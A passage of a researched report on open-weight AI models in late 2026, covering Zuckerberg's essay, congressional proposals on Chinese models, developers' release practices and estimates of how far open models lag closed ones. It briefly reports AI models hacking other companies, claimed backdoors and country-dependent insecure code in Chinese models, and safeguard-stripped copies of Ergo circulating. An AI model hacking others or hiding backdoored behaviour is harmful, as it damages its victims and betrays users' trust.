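Like Amodei, he wanted the government to keep its export controls on chips, which he thought had slowed foreign laboratories. He disagreed with Amodei about tests before release, and warned that any rule that held back American models "even by a month" could cost the country its lead. Instead of a fixed review period, he proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training and provide engineers to help repair critical systems. This would give defenders some of the early access that Amodei's argument requires, but it would not stop a company from publishing a model that the engineers found to be dangerous.

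Zuckerberg also opposed restricting Chinese open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI in fewer hands. Like Nathan Lambert in 2025, he wanted American open models to win by being better.

Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. This belief helps explain why Meta doesn't publish its best weights on the day it launches a model. It sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before it released the weights.

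### Objections to the essay

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him asking why Meta thinks it or anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to bring about a pause. His objection applies to closed models too, but it exposes a gap in Zuckerberg's essay. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment, because people would not adopt agents they couldn't trust. But many people can adopt a product and be wrong to trust it.

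Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI matters, partly as protection against AI-assisted hacking of voting and benefits systems. But he objected that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. The Apache 2.0 license partly addresses this objection because it lets anyone adapt Glimmer and sell the result without Meta's consent. The license doesn't help people build their own models, because Meta keeps its training data private.

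Others focused on Zuckerberg's motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* said he writes such essays to serve his company. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission matters for the promise of agents that serve only their users, because an agent that knows everything about someone would be very useful to advertisers. It matters less for the weights, because people can run Glimmer offline.

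### Senator Cotton and the September bill

While Meta was preparing its return, Congress had turned its attention to the Chinese models that American companies were already using. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked for strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a government-wide ban on contractors using Chinese models, and support for an American open ecosystem. The Pentagon already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and he wanted to extend that rule to other models and other departments.

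Cotton's main example was Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Moonshot's Kimi. He wrote that large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to build military software. He also claimed, citing the consultancy Booz Allen, that Chinese models write less secure code when the user is American. Open weights make this claim unusually easy to check, because anyone can download a model, give it the same task with and without signs of the user's nationality, and compare the results. His worry about hidden backdoors is harder to test, and he acknowledged that audits give only limited assurance.

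He also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The House committees that investigated the subject later found that much of this use is hard to track, so the estimate may be unreliable.

By early September a bill on open models was moving through Congress. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), it would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The approach is mild, and its success would depend on whether there was an American model that companies wanted to adopt. Muse Spark Open came out about six weeks later.

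### A plan to make companies disclose

In November three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so publicly. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the Reuters report, says companies would have to post this on their websites. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

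Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, was one likely target. It replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, which keep the data separate. Customers would learn none of this from a notice saying "we use Qwen", and might assume that Alibaba can read their messages, although it can't when someone else hosts the weights. A notice that also named the host would be more informative, but would do less to discourage companies from using Chinese models.

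Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. DeepSeek built two of its small R1 models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly used Qwen to help train Llama's successor. A rule that applied to every model trained with help from a Chinese one might cover American models, while a narrow rule would be easy to avoid.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation they had opened in April. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Cursor's developer Anysphere, and the delivery company DoorDash, and reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Their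 evidence included a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

The committees made five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose these models for their cost, for the freedom to customise them and for performance near the frontier, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants.
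3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply data that trains Chinese ones.
4. China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state policy and money behind it, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

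Three companies already known for using Chinese models can show why businesses adopt them, but not how common this is. The second finding is therefore better supported than the first. It is also close to what supporters of open weights had been telling the government since the 2025 ATOM appeal.

The third finding goes further than the published evidence supports. Anthropic's account records make deliberate copying credible, but they don't show how much of a model's ability came from it, and outsiders can't read the investigation's classified annex. To support the fourth, the chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, cite state investment, subsidised computing and an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". This is good evidence of what the government wants, but it doesn't show that developers publish weights only for that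 reason. DeepSeek's founder gave other reasons in 2024, including recruitment. The chairmen's point about charging is easier to confirm, because Moonshot's newer licence already requires large hosts to negotiate.

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but a model is easier to replace than a telephone mast. A company that rents a model can often switch by changing a few settings and repeating its tests, and the chairmen themselves estimate "months of work" to replace models built deep into products. A model is also harder to find, because people can adapt and rename it and put it inside another product without saying where it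 came from.

The committees made 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The government would start an American open-weight initiative, set a standard for recording where models come from, and test Chinese models systematically. Suppliers would provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

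The bill of materials looks the most useful of these, since a hospital can't judge the risk of a model it doesn't know it has. The proposed ban is well suited to the danger of hidden behaviour, which matters most in a power station or a weapons programme. But neither measure would do much to stop criminals from using open-weight models such as DeepSeek's to break into banks, which is the danger the chairmen describe most vividly. Criminals can download the weights regardless of what an American contractor is allowed to run.

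Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the risk of not competing in cheap open models. He expected companies and utilities to ignore security for a lower initial cost. If he is right, warnings alone won't change much, and their choices will depend on the price and quality of the American models.

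### What was in force by December

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that businesses across industries benefit from such models, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Like the signatories of the July letter, the group was defending a practice that was still legal for American companies.

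| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on American users of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | In force | Covers its staff and contractors |
| Blocks at some other agencies | In force, according to Cotton | Cover internal use |
| Wider ban on use by contractors | Proposed by Cotton in July | Would cover contractors across the government |
| Bar on federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the House committees | Would cover those tasks |
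| Promotion of American open models | Bill advanced in September | Would warn users about Chinese models |
| Disclosure on company websites | Under discussion in November | Would discourage use without forbidding it |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in July | Could prevent agreements with a sanctioned developer |

Reuters reported in November that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but it still published GLM-5.3, and Americans still downloaded the model.

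None of the later proposals goes as far as the ban that start-ups feared in July, which would have made ordinary businesses give up Chinese models altogether. Cotton's comes closest, because he did not say whether contractors could keep using Chinese models on their private work. The House committees' version applies only to the federal work itself.

Even the narrower version could affect companies that never deal with the government. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant built on Kimi to 1,000 companies, 50 of which do federal work. It could offer those 50 a version built on an American model and keep Kimi for the rest. But if maintaining two versions costs $300,000 a year and Kimi saves only $200,000 a year on the other 950 customers, the start-up will drop Kimi for all of them. A good American open-weight model would make that switch cheaper, so the committees' plan to build one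 matters to start-ups as well as to the Pentagon.

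## Which developers release weights in December 2026

By December 2026, nearly every large AI developer had published the weights of at least one language model. Anthropic was the only one of the 14 developers in this table that had not. The others differed mainly in whether they published the weights of their best model or kept them private to sell access to it.

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Licence | Best model open? | Policy or usual practice | Signed July letter? |
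|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None | No | Sells access only; opposes a ban on open weights | No |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No | Open models complement its paid ones | Yes |
| Google | Gemma 4, April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No | Open models complement Gemini | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's own, with commercial limits | No | Generally keeps its most advanced models closed | Yes |
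| Microsoft | Phi-4 family, 2025 | MIT | Probably not | Publishes small models; rents out other developers' models | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok 2.5, August 2025 | xAI's own | No | Publishes old versions after replacing them | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | Apache 2.0 for many earlier small models | Unclear | Publishes small models; has kept some top ones closed | No |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Amazon's own; large hosts need a contract | Apparently | Offers open weights to give customers control | Yes |
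| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Nvidia's own for earlier Nemotron models | Yes | Publishes weights and much of the training data | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Not confirmed | Apparently | Publishes weights after a preview for customers | Yes |
| Reflection | Beam, October 2026 | Not confirmed | Yes | Argues that customers can own AI only if it is open | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Own licence for Kimi K3; large hosts need a contract | Yes | Publishes weights after a short period of paid access | No |
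| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, by September 2026 | MIT for R1 | Apparently | Its founder said in 2024 that it would stay open | No |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | MIT | Yes | Delayed the weights two weeks to strengthen controls | No |

Microsoft and xAI may have published newer weights than the well-known models in the table.

### Developers that keep their best models closed

Anthropic has more to lose than most developers from releasing the weights of its best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every other publicly available model on 3 December. Dario Amodei cites misuse and loss of control as reasons for caution, and Anthropic also has a commercial reason for it.

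OpenAI and Google need their open-weight models to be good enough to attract developers without replacing their paid products. OpenAI's gpt-oss is getting too old to attract developers. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (22 October 2026), includes no newer OpenAI model in its timeline of key open-weight releases.

Meta publishes a much larger model than either company but keeps its newest one, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed that, though Mark Zuckerberg had worried in 2025 that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors.

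Like Llama, the release probably doesn't qualify for the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act, because its free terms don't cover every developer. Kitson suggests that the release does qualify.

Microsoft releases the weights of small models such as the Phi family, but it launched a larger one, MAI-1, as a closed model in 2025. It sells access to other developers' models, so it can profit from open weights without releasing the weights of its own best models.

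Elon Musk said in early 2025 that xAI would publish each version of Grok once the next was fully out. The company released Grok 2.5 that August, a month after launching Grok 4, under a licence that forbids using it to train other models. xAI loses few sales under this policy. Waiting also gives the company time to notice misuse while it can still respond, as Google recommended to NTIA in 2024 for the most capable models.

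### Developers that publish their best models

Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, explaining that customers had said open weights put them "in control of their AI". The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and works only with text. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon had optimised Ergo for the company's own chips.

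Amazon rents out those chips and sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its model-hosting service. Amazon executive Peter DeSantis conceded that Ergo does not match the best closed models, so Amazon gave up few sales by releasing the weights.

The licence protects the hosting business. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a company that sells access to the model needs a separate contract if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Microsoft and Google would need one to sell access, however little they earned from Ergo. A company that uses Ergo inside its own product, such as a customer service chat, needs no contract.

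Customers' control therefore depends on whether they can run the model themselves. The smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of its larger GB300s. If a European company uses Bedrock instead, Amazon may process its requests anywhere in the world, because Bedrock does not offer EU-only processing for Ergo.

Amazon also forbids users from bypassing the model's safeguards. One day after the release, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face.

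Nvidia has a different reason to publish. It sells chips to people who train models and to people who run them, so it gains when others learn to build their own models. That may help explain why it shares so much of its training data. Lambert uses Nemotron as his main example of a model between open-weight and open-source, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it.

Nvidia also loses little revenue by publishing its best model, because few customers would pay for it. In Amazon's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 4.1% of a set of software tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo.

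Mistral previewed Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in early October, then trained it for three more weeks using customer feedback before publishing the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the early testers were governments and businesses. Some customers already use the model to look for ways attackers could break into their own applications.

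Reflection, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, released Beam, its first open-weight model, on 16 October. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". But a customer who owns a copy of Beam still depends on Reflection for a better model.

Reflection is trying to compete with cheap Chinese models on the number of tokens Beam needs, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explains. The reasoning is simple:

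cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

A model that charges $3 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens per task costs 60 cents per task, while one that charges $2 per million but uses 500,000 costs $1. Beam has 501 billion parameters. According to the developers' own published scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks.

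Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable model releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so none of them is open-source in the strict sense.

Whether a company signed the July letter is a poor guide to whether it releases the weights of its best model. Nine of the ten American and European developers in the table signed. Four of the nine release the weights of their best model, and the other five keep theirs closed or probably do. Moonshot and Zhipu release the weights of their best models but did not sign the letter, which is about American leadership.

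The letter also does not explain the large releases from Meta, Reflection, Mistral and Amazon that followed between October and December. Models of this size take months to plan and train, so some of these companies were probably working on them when they signed. Amazon had no open-weight model of its own at the time, and its interest in open weights came from hosting other developers' models.

### Why Chinese developers publish, and how they are becoming stricter

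Open weights help Chinese developers reach customers who would never send data to a server in China. Low prices attract customers too. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, citing a Hugging Face report from the autumn, lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50.

Chinese developers also have too few advanced chips to meet demand themselves, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3, so they benefit when other companies host their models. Chinese chip makers benefit as well. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for the model on its Atlas and Ascend systems. If such systems run Chinese models well, developers need fewer American chips.

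Government policy is another motive. The report by the House Homeland Security and China committees adds to the evidence that Beijing wants international influence through open models. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers build so much around a product that they find it hard to leave. The committees' chairmen also write that state support helps leading developers bear heavy losses.

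That money would help explain how the developers can afford to give models away, whether or not their executives share the government's aims.

However, subsidies may not last. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert (2026) sees the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. Developers need revenue to pay for the next model, and some Chinese companies have started to keep more of it.

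Amazon's licence for Ergo has the same $20 million threshold as Kimi K3's. This weakens the House chairmen's argument that such terms are evidence that China is starting to charge for dependence it has created. Any developer that pays for training, in any country, has a reason to stop a large cloud company from reselling its model without paying. The newer terms are not universal in China either, since Zhipu released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence.

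Moonshot's prices have risen close to American ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot offered the model through its paid API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as promised. The twelve-day delay was short, but it let Moonshot sell the model without competition from other hosts while interest was greatest.

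Alibaba has gone further by keeping some of its best models closed, as it did in the spring. On 19 July it previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The investor Tunguz (2026) included it in a wave of open releases he expected over the following weeks. The 27-billion-parameter version later became popular on Hugging Face. It is useful to people with modest hardware, but it doesn't replace the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, which is about 90 times its size.

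The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would matter more than any licence because it could affect every Chinese developer at once. But the evidence for one is thin. Officials may consider a restriction without adopting it, and Moonshot still published its flagship model in November.

Moonshot said that it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Cutting such data is a better precaution than relying on refusals, though it probably works less well against hacking than it would in biology.

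### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind. He used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score:

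lag = date of measurement − date when a closed model first reached that score

K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

The result depends on the measurement date. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model replaced it. Comparing models on their release dates avoids this problem.

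| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases don't show open-weight models steadily catching up. Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword had used a similar look-back method to forecast that they would. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, he predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, for which Raschka found a three-month lag.

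The method also exaggerates small differences in score, because closed models improve in jumps. Ergo's lag is measured from the launch of Fable 5 in June. If Ergo had scored just above Fable 5, its lag would have been measured from the next closed model to set a record, which came out no later than September. A point or two more could therefore have shortened the lag by up to 84 days.

Another problem is that developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on ones with private data. Amazon's comparison shows a similar contrast between DeepSWE, a public coding test, and the very long tasks Amazon kept out of its training data.

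| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9% | 13.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 69.2% | 7.3% |

On the long tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeded more than five times as often as K3.1 Pro, although K3.1 Pro appears to have overtaken the best closed models if only the DeepSWE scores are considered. Amazon chose the long tasks from its own businesses and ran the tests, so its finding that Ergo beats K3.1 Pro needs outside confirmation. The wide gap between Ergo and the closed models is more credible because Amazon had no reason to make its own model look weak.

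A model can score much lower than another and still be only a short time behind it. Both open-weight models did better on the long tasks than GPT-5.5, so the closed developers had gained most of their lead within one generation. But an average lag of three months would be little help to a business that needs to know whether an agent can complete a long project alone.

Scores also depend on who runs a test and which version of it they use. Mistral reported 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon measured 30.1%. Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main index in October, behind only Opus 5.5, but KIberblick reported a score of 47 in December. The most likely explanation is that the index changed, since Artificial Analysis revises the tests it includes. For this reason, Raschka used a separate Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time.

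Other estimates are close to his. The Hugging Face report puts the lag at two to five months, a range that includes Epoch AI's average of four. Mozilla reached 4.4 months by comparing how long a software task can be, measured in the time a person would need, before a model fails half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length they could handle doubled every 5.5 months:

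lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's forecast is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, and open-weight developers would also have to keep finding money for larger models.

Task length and test scores do not measure reliability. 4o4-ai quotes Lambert's view that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. The estimates also cover only publicly available models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the best open-weight model is more than three months behind the real frontier.
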